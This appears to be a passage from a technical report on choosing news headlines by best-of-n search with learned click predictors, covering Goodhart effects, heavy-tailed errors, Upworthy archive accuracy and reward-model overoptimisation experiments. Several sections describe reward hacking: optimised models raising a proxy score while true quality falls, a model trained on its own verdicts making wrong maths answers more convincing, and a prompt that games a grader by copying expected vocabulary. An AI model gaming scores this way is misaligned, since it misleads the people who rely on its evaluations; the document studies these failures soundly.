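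The answer depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the chance of an error above *x* shrinks as *x* grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution it shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while power laws are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that selection eventually gains nothing, so that the average appeal of the selected candidates returns to that of all candidates, under these conditions:

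- The error is independent of appeal.
- Appeal has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. When two such errors add up to a very large total, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- Appeal has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. For some power *q* greater than 1,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{t^{q}\,P(\text{appeal} > t)}{P(\text{error} > t)} = 0$$

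The theorem is about a fixed cutoff, but it also applies to best-of-*n*, because the winner is equivalent to a random draw from all the headlines that would outscore the runner-up. The runner-up's score therefore acts as the cutoff, and it rises as *n* grows.

Suppose half the candidates are good, with an appeal of 1, and half are bad, with an appeal of −1. To reach a cutoff score of 10, a good headline needs an error of at least 9 and a bad one needs at least 11. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2, an error of at least 9 is about 180 times as likely as one of at least 11, so nearly every headline that passes is good. If instead the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*² (for *x* of 2 or more), an error of at least 9 is only about 1.5 times as likely as one of at least 11.

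| Cutoff | Average appeal with normal errors | Average appeal with power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With power-law errors, raising the cutoff from 3 to 100 removes nearly all of the benefit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law. They find that when the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

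The average in the last column approaches zero but never falls below it. As long as errors are independent of appeal, a better headline needs a smaller error in its favour to pass any cutoff, so selection can't do worse on average than a random pick, however heavy the tail of the errors. In the example with the phrase, expected appeal falls to −0.98 because the errors aren't independent of appeal, and the most overrated headlines are bad ones.

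Light tails don't guarantee success either. Kwa and colleagues prove that average appeal grows without limit if appeal itself has no upper limit and the error is independent and has a light enough tail. But they also give an example where selection fails even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of appeal. In that example, only candidates of middling appeal have any error in their scores, so very high scores come almost entirely from lucky middling candidates, and the search stops finding exceptional ones.

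To see which case applies in practice, the same team looked at the scores of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for strings with extreme scores found only modest scores. Heavy-tailed errors would normally produce heavy-tailed scores, so the errors are probably light-tailed, although no search can cover all possible strings. But light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would not have caused the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues saw in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the true reward fell because the errors depended on quality, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

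They also show that limiting KL divergence does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. A generator can write normally almost all the time and very rarely produce a text with an enormous score. This can make its average score arbitrarily high while its KL divergence from the original generator stays close to zero. Bounding the score prevents this in RL but doesn't change which headline best-of-*n* picks.

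### Finding the turning point

Because best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, its results depend on how average appeal varies with a headline's rank. Let *g(u)* be the average appeal of headlines at rank *u*, where *u* is again the share of the generator's output that scores lower. The winner's rank has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected appeal of the pick is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 g(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

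Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the amount of search beyond which the true reward falls while the score keeps rising. They find it by setting the derivative of *f* to zero:

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The factor 1 + *n* ln *u* is negative for ranks below e^(−1/*n*) and positive above it, so a slightly longer search picks its winner less often from below that rank and more often from above it. When one headline in 200 contains the phrase, the threshold is about 22 candidates, where the dividing rank is 95.6%. Most headlines in the top 4.4% are better than average, but the top 0.5% all contain the phrase. At the threshold, the gain from picking the better headlines more often cancels the loss from picking those with the phrase more often.

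Besides steady improvement, Khalaf and colleagues describe three patterns that can occur as the number of candidates grows. The true reward can rise and then fall (reward hacking), fall and then rise ("reward grokking"), or only fall (immediate decline). Reward hacking occurs when a headline's appeal rises with its score over most of the range but drops at the highest scores.

Their main theorem, that these four patterns are the only ones possible for any bounded true reward, is too strong. It relies on *f* having at most one turning point, but *f* can have two. Suppose that appeal is 1 for headlines between the 50th and 90th percentiles of score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The expected appeal rises from 0.40 for a random headline to 0.61 for the best of three, falls to 0.05 for the best of 45, and climbs back to 0.63 for the best of 1,000.

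The claim does hold if *g* has a single peak, as it does in the example with the phrase. Once results start to fall, they won't recover, so a publisher who sees them fall can stop adding candidates. If there are several kinds of exploit and a few brilliant headlines at different score levels, results could fall and then recover.

### The dispute over best-of-n

Even with the ideal number of candidates, another method might use the same predictor better than best-of-*n*. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that another method does better in some cases. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that well-tuned best-of-*n* is essentially optimal. The two results don't contradict each other because they measure success and error differently.

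Huang and colleagues measure success by the average true reward, and compare best-of-*n* with an ideal writer of the publisher's choosing. Up to a constant factor, and once *n* is large enough, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

Here *R* is the largest possible reward and ε² is the predictor's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary output. *C* measures how well the generator's output covers what the ideal writer would produce. If the ideal writer chose at random from the best 1% of the generator's headlines, *C* would be 100. The first term shrinks as *n* grows, because a larger batch is more likely to include something as good as the ideal writer's work. The second term is the loss from exploiting the predictor's errors, which grows with *n*.

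Rare exploits can explain the square root. Suppose one candidate in *n* is overrated by √*n* ε and the predictor scores all the others perfectly. The mean squared error is then (1/*n*) × *n*ε² = ε², and a batch of *n* has about a 63% chance of containing an overrated candidate. A predictor with a small average error can therefore still make rare large errors, and a longer search can find errors that are both rarer and larger.

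The best choice of *n* balances the two terms. The shortfall is then roughly proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. If a better predictor cut ε to an eighth of its value, the bound on the shortfall would fall to a quarter for best-of-*n* and to an eighth for the best possible method. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which no choice of *n* closes this gap, and propose a different algorithm that does. They also note that a developer may be unable to tell at what *n* the true reward starts to fall, especially for an individual prompt.

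However, they find that tuned best-of-*n* is close to optimal if the ideal writer is never more than a fixed number of times as likely as the generator to produce any given text. The writer who chooses at random from the generator's best 1% meets this condition, because each of those headlines becomes exactly 100 times as likely. A publisher with that modest aim would gain little from a more sophisticated method. Best-of-*n* falls further short of optimal when the ideal writer strongly prefers a few texts that the generator almost never produces.

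Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate, the chance that the pick is truly better than another headline from the same generator. They replace squared error with pairwise error, which is 100% minus the pairwise accuracy on the generator's own output. They point out that doubling every score changes the squared error but not the pick. Reward models learn from comparisons, so it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists.

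With these measures, the loss from exploiting errors is at most about *n* times the pairwise error, apart from a logarithmic factor. A second term again accounts for good headlines that the generator rarely writes. Sriraman and Block prove that no method that samples and scores can guarantee a substantially better result than best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n*. They agree with Huang and colleagues that too large an *n* still leads to reward hacking.

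Win rate is less sensitive than expected appeal to terrible headlines, because each lost comparison counts as one loss however bad the headline is. Suppose we take the best of 25 headlines, and one headline in 200 contains the phrase. If headlines with the phrase have an appeal of −1, the expected appeal is 0.75 and the win rate is about 70%. If their appeal is −10, perhaps because the phrase is libellous, the expected appeal falls to −0.31 but the win rate only drops to about 68%. The cases that Huang and colleagues use against best-of-*n* depend on rare texts with very different rewards, and such texts hardly affect the win rate.

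The two measures agree when the true reward has only two values, such as acceptable and unacceptable. Otherwise the choice depends on what the publisher cares about. Total clicks depend on averages, so Huang and colleagues' measure fits them better, although one headline can do only limited damage because it can't get fewer than zero clicks. Damage to a reputation has no such limit, and a win rate wouldn't show how large it was.

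Neither theorem is much use for a search over six headlines with a predictor as weak as Nextdoor's. Its pairwise error of 33% makes Sriraman and Block's error term about 2.2, leaving out the unknown constant, but a win rate can't fall short by more than 1. Jung and An's models exceed 85% accuracy on clearly separated pairs, but at 85% the term is still 1.7. It would drop to about 0.3 if the predictor were right 99% of the time.

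## How well headline success can be predicted

In the normal-error model, the gain from picking the best of several headlines is proportional to *r*, the correlation between score and appeal. Archives of past headlines give some idea of the size of *r*, but most of the evidence comes from one site, Upworthy, and researchers report it using several measures that can't be compared directly.

### The Upworthy Research Archive

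Upworthy's editors wrote several "packages" for an article, each with a headline and usually an image, and the site showed each visitor one at random. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the results as *The Upworthy Research Archive*. It covers 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, with 150,817 packages, 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks. Each row contains a package's headline, an image identifier, the date, and the numbers of impressions and clicks. The archive doesn't include image files or data on individual readers.

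The editors tested only the packages they thought most promising. They watched the results come in and stopped when they were satisfied, without setting a sample size in advance. The package under test was sometimes at the bottom of the page, so the impressions include visitors who never scrolled down to it.

In *Author Correction*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported that randomisation had probably failed between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014, when Upworthy ran 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total. The site's software still chose packages at random, but a web cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic, apparently served only one package at a time. The packages in a test may therefore have reached different audiences. Matias and colleagues advise leaving these tests out of causal analyses. The team behind the Upworthy Research Archive checked six earlier studies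 with their authors and found that the fault had not materially affected any findings.

### Picking the best of several

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) measured how often a language model could pick the headline with the highest click-through rate in a test. It used the 17,681 tests that compared headlines, which averaged 4.4 headlines each, and held out 3,263 tests for evaluation. Some models only received a prompt, while others learned from past results through fine-tuning or a regression on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

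| Method | Picked the best headline |
|---|---|
| Random guess, as reported | 33.0% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 29.8% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 37.9% |
| GPT-4, prompted with two solved examples | 40.0% |
| Linear regression on OpenAI embeddings | 46.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 48.8% |

The figure for random guessing looks too high. Half of the 17,681 tests had four headlines and only 9% had two, so a random guess should be right about 25% of the time, unless the held-out tests had unusually few headlines. If the baseline is 25%, even GPT-3.5 did slightly better than chance, and the fine-tuned models were right nearly twice as often as random guessing.

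These models are old, but newer ones have not clearly improved on this measure. Jung and An fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tests from before October 2014 and evaluated it on 4,407 later groups of headlines. Their two best versions picked the winner 46% and 47% of the time, compared with 25.1% for guessing. *Comparative Analysis of Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 35.7% for a fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters and 42.8% for a regression on embeddings.

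Maiorano (2026) reports a much higher figure in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* GPT-4.1, with no training on clicks, picked the winner 61.7% of the time when asked to score headlines as a generic reader. But Maiorano used only the 190 of 1,695 tests in which the winner was clearly ahead of every rival. These tests are easier, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is better than Jung and An's trained models. On the same tests, accuracy fell to 42.0% when Maiorano averaged the scores of ten simulated readers with different demographic profiles.

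Missing the winner doesn't always lose many clicks, because the second-best headline may be nearly as good. When GPT-4.1 chose as a generic reader, its pick's click rate was on average 65% of the way from the worst headline's rate to the best one's.

### Choosing between two

Jung and An also measured pairwise accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%. They took the most clearly separated pair of headlines from each test, but only if the difference was statistically significant. This gave 2,892 pairs and excluded a third of the tests.

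| Predictor | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 72.1% |
| Classifier on embeddings | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks (four methods) | 82.7–87.4% |

Better prompting helped only a little. With more reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, Opus 5.5 reached 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs. The prompted models also misjudged headlines with a question mark. These tended to lose, but the prompted Qwen3-8B favoured them, and Opus 5.5 predicted less than half of the real penalty.

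The same trained model produced both the 87.4% pairwise accuracy and the 47% rate for picking the best of several headlines. Under the normal-error model, the pairwise figure implies an *r* of 0.92, so picking the best of six should gain 1.17 standard deviations of appeal. Finding the best of four headlines 47% of the time implies an *r* of only about 0.51, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 67% on ordinary pairs, much like Nextdoor's. The gain from six candidates is then about 0.65 standard deviations. The true *r* is probably between these values, because choosing clearly separated pairs inflates the first and noise in the click counts lowers the second.

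In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) used only simple features, such as pronouns, emotional words and length, to predict the better headline in pairs that were not filtered for statistical significance. They chose correctly in 54.4% of 24,333 pairs. When the pairs were split into fifths by gap in click rate, accuracy peaked at 58.3% in one of the fifths with larger gaps.

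### Simulating an A/B test

A publisher may also want to know how large an effect will be. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) studies whether a language model's predictions can replace readers' clicks. It treats the prediction as a surrogate, an idea from medical trials, where a blood test may be used in place of an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as survival.

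The method uses past tests to learn what click rate usually goes with a given prediction, and applies that relationship to new headlines. It recovers the true average effect only if two conditions hold. The prediction, along with known details such as the headline's length, must capture everything about the change in wording that affects clicks. The relationship between predictions and clicks must also be the same for the new headlines as for the old ones.

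Persson and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's predictions with real clicks in 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. The question lowered the real click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The model's raw predictions, averaged over ten attempts, implied a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. Two flexible correction methods raised the predicted drop to 0.072 and 0.079 points. The remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance, but the better correction recovered only about two-thirds of the effect.

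An average effect across hundreds of tests can be right even when the predictions for individual tests are poor. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examined whether a change in an automatic evaluation score predicts the change in readers' behaviour. Across 183 Upworthy changes, the relationship was weak, even though both the score and the behaviour were measured precisely. The paper's example decision rule, which limits the chance of publishing a change that does no good, sent all 183 to a live A/B test.

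### Hacker News titles

Predictors of Hacker News success usually compare titles of different posts. *Social Media Success Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.685 for a model that predicts whether a post will reach 100 points. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Among the tenth of posts that the model scored highest, 62% reached 100 points, about 1.9 times the overall rate.

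This AUC is not comparable with pairwise accuracy on Upworthy, even though both involve pairs, because the AUC, like Woolf's 63%, partly measures how well a model recognises popular subjects.

The score also depends on how the data is split. An earlier version of the model scored 0.714 when its developer divided the posts at random, because similar stories appeared in both the training and test sets. Training on older posts and testing on newer ones reduced this to 0.693. The developer then chose a simpler model, which scored 0.685.

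### What limits accuracy

Part of the apparent error comes from chance in the click counts. The average Upworthy package had 3,569 impressions and 54 clicks, and a count of that size varies by chance with a standard deviation of about seven. A headline that is truly 10% better than another will therefore get more clicks only about 69% of the time, and one that is 20% better about 84% of the time, so even a perfect predictor could score no higher on such pairs.

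Keeping only statistically significant results removes many headlines that won by luck, but not reliably. Maiorano points out that the usual significance calculations assume a fixed sample size, but Upworthy's editors looked at the results to decide when to stop a test. Some apparent winners may therefore have been ahead by luck when an editor ended the test.

**Pairs with similar click rates** are also harder to predict. Jung and An divided their pairs into thirds by the gap in click rate. The small trained model was right on 87.1% of pairs in the third with the largest gaps and 79.8% in the third with the smallest. All of these pairs had passed the significance filter. More training data helps, but with diminishing returns. Going from a quarter of the data to half raised the accuracy of one of the 8B models from 77.8% to 84.5%, and using all of it added only two more points.

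**Influences outside the headline** limit any predictor that reads only text. An Upworthy test can hold the image constant, but the predictor has no information about whether a headline suits that image. Information about the reader can improve predictions more than a better model can. Jung and An trained a model on MSN news clicks to pick out the one article a reader had clicked from a short list. It was right 28.9% of the time using the titles alone and 38.2% when it also had the reader's recent clicks, compared with 21.8% for guessing.

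**Audiences change** from one day to the next. Upworthy's staff told Matias and colleagues that when an article about a celebrity spread widely, the celebrity's fans could make up most of the readers in any test running at the time. Changes over a year or two seem to matter less. Jung and An trained a classifier only on tests from before late June 2013 and evaluated it on headlines from 2015. Its accuracy fell by 3.3 points, and more than half of that loss came from having less training data. Neither result covers the decade since, and Ye and colleagues warn that readers' preferences may have changed considerably.

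### From past headlines to generated ones

All of these figures describe headlines that people wrote, but a search depends on how accurately the predictor ranks a generator's highest-scoring headlines. Those are hard to rank even if the predictor works as well on generated text as on the archive. In the normal-error model, if a predictor that picks the better headline in 66.85% of random pairs scores six candidates, its first choice is truly better than its second only about 60% of the time, because their scores are usually close.

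The archive also underrepresents bad headlines, because Upworthy's editors chose which headlines to test. A companion file lists 78,232 packages that were never tested, including some that the editors rejected, and no one knows how readers would have responded to them. A predictor trained on the tested headlines has had little chance to learn what is wrong with the rejected ones, and a generator may write headlines like them.

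There is some evidence that predictors can cope with unfamiliar wording. Jung and An removed every training pair that contained a question mark, then did the same for digits, quotations and the first person. In each case, the classifier's accuracy on headlines with the missing feature fell by less than three points. Persson and colleagues fitted their correction on the earlier 80% of their tests and applied it to the rest. The two sets overlapped by only about 18% in the predictions and other details that the correction used, but the estimated average effect was off by at most 0.013 percentage points. However, Upworthy's editors wrote the headlines in both experiments, and neither team selected them for high scores.

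A publisher who relies on the predictor may also stop collecting the results that would expose its errors. This happens if the publisher runs headlines with very high scores untested, discards those with very low scores, and A/B tests only the ones in between. Schultzberg warns that the relationship between scores and clicks could then change at both extremes without anyone noticing, unless the publisher keeps testing a random sample of the very high and very low scorers.

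## Experiments in which the true score is known

To measure where a longer search starts to do harm, researchers need the true score of every candidate, which is expensive to get from human judges or A/B tests. In laboratory experiments, they avoid this expense by using a large reward model as the judge and treating its score as the true one.

### A reward model as the judge

Gao and colleagues introduced this design at OpenAI in 2022. A generator writes two answers to the same prompt, and the large model, called the gold reward model, scores both. The researchers record only which answer scored higher. They train a smaller reward model on many such records, as they would on human preferences, and then optimise text against the smaller model. The gold model also scores the optimised text, but the search does not use that score. The researchers can therefore measure both scores at any *n*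 without paying anyone to read the answers.

The judge needs to be larger than the predictor for the experiment to resemble real use. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a reward model of limited size to capture. A large judge puts the small predictor in a similar position.

The gold model in the 2022 experiments had 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the predictors had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of them for testing. The main generator, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, answered general instructions. Gao and colleagues scaled the scores so that the generator's ordinary answers average zero and the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1.

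One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the winning answers when a predictor with 12 million parameters made the choice:

| Candidates | Winning answer | Predictor's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
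| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search selected the right answer from ten candidates but a wrong one from 30. The gold score for a single question jumps about like this as candidates are added. Averaged over many questions, it rises smoothly, levels off and then falls, while the predictor's score keeps rising.

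### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the average gold score for each method of optimisation. Both formulas use *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

For best-of-*n*, α is the initial rate at which the gold score rises, and β determines how quickly the rise slows. Both depend on the predictor. In the normal-error model, the pick's appeal rises almost in a straight line with *d*, so β would be zero and α would be about 1.3*r*. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which an intensive search reaches answers unlike those the predictor learned from.

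They chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. They then tested it on a search over 60,000 candidates (about 10 nats), and it predicted the new results well.

The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2β*d*, so it peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). (The caption of Gao and colleagues' plot of peak scores gives the height as α/(2β), which is the position.) They plot α and β without printing their values, so the values used here are illustrative. If α is 0.6, roughly what the normal-error model gives for a predictor with 65% accuracy, and β is 0.15, the peak is at *d* = 0.6/0.3 = 2, where *d*² is 4 nats. Solving log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* = 4 gives about 147 candidates.

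| Candidates | KL (nats) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.59 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.40 |

Six candidates give about three-quarters of the largest possible gain. After the peak, the gain falls slowly because *d* grows only with the square root of log *n*. The gain doesn't disappear until *d* = 4, which would take about 24 million candidates.

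The RL curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that RL uses about ten times as much KL as best-of-*n*. The two methods look more alike when Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against the predictor's score, although RL reaches a higher peak.

The RL formula also fits results from methods that train a generator directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the true score, and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

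### What moves the peak

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger predictors gave higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as the predictors grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, predictors of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped, whereas training four times on the same ones didn't. A publisher with results from only a few hundred A/B tests might have the same problem, although today's pretrained models are a better starting point.

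A larger generator made less difference to the peak. Gao and colleagues compared their usual generator with one of 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its two scores was about the same. They tried only these two sizes.

They also found weak evidence that predictors with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whether that loss came from a larger model or more data. But the later *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the optimised generator, and reward models of similar accuracy gave different results. A publisher therefore can't tell from a predictor's accuracy where the peak will be.

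### Human judges

OpenAI had already seen the same rise and fall with human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then used RL to train a generator against it. Up to a point, this worked well. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those the posters had written themselves. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

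When Stiennon and colleagues optimised harder against the reward model, people liked the summaries less, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Some of the successful models' gain also came from writing longer summaries than the human-written ones. Correcting for length lowered the preference for their summaries by about five percentage points.

Those results come from RL. For best-of-*n*, the closest comparison is *WebGPT*, whose best version picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. OpenAI reports that people significantly preferred the selected answers even with best-of-4, a search about as small as choosing among six headlines.

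### Recent reward models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the synthetic design with newer and larger models. Their judge had 70 billion parameters and their predictors 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the predictors on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and searched over up to 8,192 answers.

The height of the peak grew in line with the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, so each doubling of *M* raised the peak less than the one before. For the smallest predictor, log *M* without the square root fitted almost equally well. With noise-free labels, the square root fitted clearly better for the two larger predictors.

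Their explanation is a simple model in which the predictor has to choose among normally distributed rewards, knowing only the outcomes of *M* comparisons. They prove that the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and *p* is the share of possible texts that would suit a given prompt. While *K* is the smaller of the two quantities, the amount of search limits the gain. Once *K* passes the logarithm, the data limit it and further search has nothing to add. Because *K* is roughly log *n* − 1 for best-of-*n*, the useful number of candidates can grow at most in rough proportion to the number of comparisons.

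Aouad and colleagues plot their best-of-*n* curves but don't give the *n* at which the curves peak. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) does give these values. For a more reliable measure than a gold model, it uses tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and programming problems, and counts how often the highest-scoring answer is correct. It tests 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with up to 32 answers to choose from.

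Only four of the 65 combinations showed a clear decline, all of them on programming problems:

| Reward model | Best *n* | Loss of correctness by *n* = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

For the last three, any selection was worse than taking a random answer, and they gave a disproportionate share of their highest scores to incorrect programs. Large size did not prevent this, since Nemotron has 340 billion parameters. Light-tailed errors may not have prevented it either, since Kwa and colleagues had found no sign of heavy tails in a Starling model of the same size. The benchmark was published in 2024, so the data don't include the newest reward models.

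Gui and colleagues also ran a longer search, with 256 candidate answers to each maths problem and four reward models. When the models were given the question and the answer together, none showed a clear decline in the correctness of the answers it selected. One of them, Tulu-3 8B, did best with 64 candidates in that format. When it was given only the answer, its pairwise accuracy fell from 74% to 58%, and the correctness of its selections peaked at four candidates, then fell by six percentage points by 256.

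The missing question doesn't fully explain the decline, because the clear decline disappeared when Gui and colleagues hid the question but otherwise kept the usual layout. They suspect the change of layout was partly to blame. A headline predictor could have the same problem if a publisher trained it on headlines with article summaries and then gave it headlines alone.

The peak has therefore not moved in one direction since 2022. In Gui and colleagues' tests, it ranged from one candidate to the full 256, depending on the reward model, the task and how they presented the text.

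Overoptimisation still occurs in RL. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained to satisfy checklists for medical answers. The model's true score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score it was optimising kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

### Language models as judges

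A publisher with no archive of A/B tests could ask a language model to score candidate headlines instead. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its top-rated answer was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On average, picking the top-rated answer achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have.

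Across all the answers, GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. But much of that agreement was about which prompts had generally received good answers, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. In the normal-error model, best-of-*n* achieves a fraction *r* of the possible gain, which would be 27% here. Ties probably account for some of the shortfall. GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same rating 67% of the time. Landesberg found that asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly recovered much of the lost information.

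GPT-5 was a weak judge in this test, but following its ratings was better than choosing at random. Training a generator against a weak judge can have a worse result. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to school maths problems. The share of answers it accepted as correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, this inflation didn't occur.

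The true score in this case stalled instead of falling. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered, which left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap between accepted and correct answers after training was only about 9 points. Other models accepted many of the same wrong answers, so the effect was not just due to a quirk of one judge. Zhou reports the same pattern in programming and competition maths with best-of-*n*, without any training.

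A single change of prompt can exploit a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case in which a rewritten prompt raised a model's score for the quality of its stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its actual task.

### What a synthetic judge leaves out

A gold reward model makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge in the riddle example. Because it is the same kind of model as the predictors it trains, both may overrate the same phrase. The gold score then rises along with the predictor's, and the experiment records an improvement that a human reader would not see. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models could make their synthetic results differ from real ones.

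Their labels were also unrealistically consistent, because the answer with the higher gold score always won. People are much less consistent, and in the summarisation project OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of noise by drawing their gold model's labels at random, with the higher-scoring answer more likely to win, which changed about a third of the labels. The height of the peak still followed the square root of log *M*, though less closely.

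Enough data averages out random noise of this kind, but not a bias that most labellers share, such as a preference for confident wording. Gao and colleagues say their design can't capture overoptimisation caused by such a bias.

Anthropic used a variant that starts from real human choices. As Lambert describes it, the company split its preference data in half, trained a reward model with 52 billion parameters on each half, optimised against one and scored the results with both. This method keeps the noise in human judgements, but it can't expose a mistake that labellers make consistently, because both models learn it.

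### Six candidates

At *n* = 6, the fitted curves predict a gain, but a smaller one than the predictor's score suggests. Six candidates correspond to *d* = 0.98, near the start of a range that Gao and colleagues extended to 3.2. Six would be past the peak only if β were more than half of α. It would be worse than a random pick only if β were larger than α, and the best number of candidates would then be one or two.

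In Gui and colleagues' programming tests, three reward models had their best result with one candidate and a fourth with two, so such predictors exist. They made up four of the 65 combinations. A shorter search would not have made the first three useful, because they ranked that kind of text badly even when choosing between only two answers. A publisher with such a predictor should stop using it to choose headlines.

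The synthetic experiments probably make this failure look rarer than it would be for headlines. Gao and colleagues, like Aouad and colleagues, trained their predictors on answers from the generator they later searched over. A publisher who trains a predictor on Upworthy's archive and then scores a language model's headlines with it lacks that advantage, and the curves don't show how well the predictor would rank those headlines.

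## Experiments that optimise headlines against a predictor

Researchers and developers have used trained scorers to shape new headlines since at least 2019. Most of them trained the generator on the score or used it to guide the generator's choice of words, and both methods can push the output much further than picking the best of six headlines. Their experiments still show what errors headline predictors make and how people have tried to correct them.

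### A score for sensationalism

In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) wanted to generate sensational Chinese headlines but had no labelled examples for training a scorer. They used about 170,000 headlines with many comments from Tencent News, a popular Chinese news site, as sensational examples, and a similar number written by a summarisation model as plain ones. They trained a small neural network to tell the two groups apart. On a separate set of 100 headlines, it agreed with the majority of 11 human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scorer may partly have learned to recognise the source of a headline, since one group came from a news site and the other from a machine.

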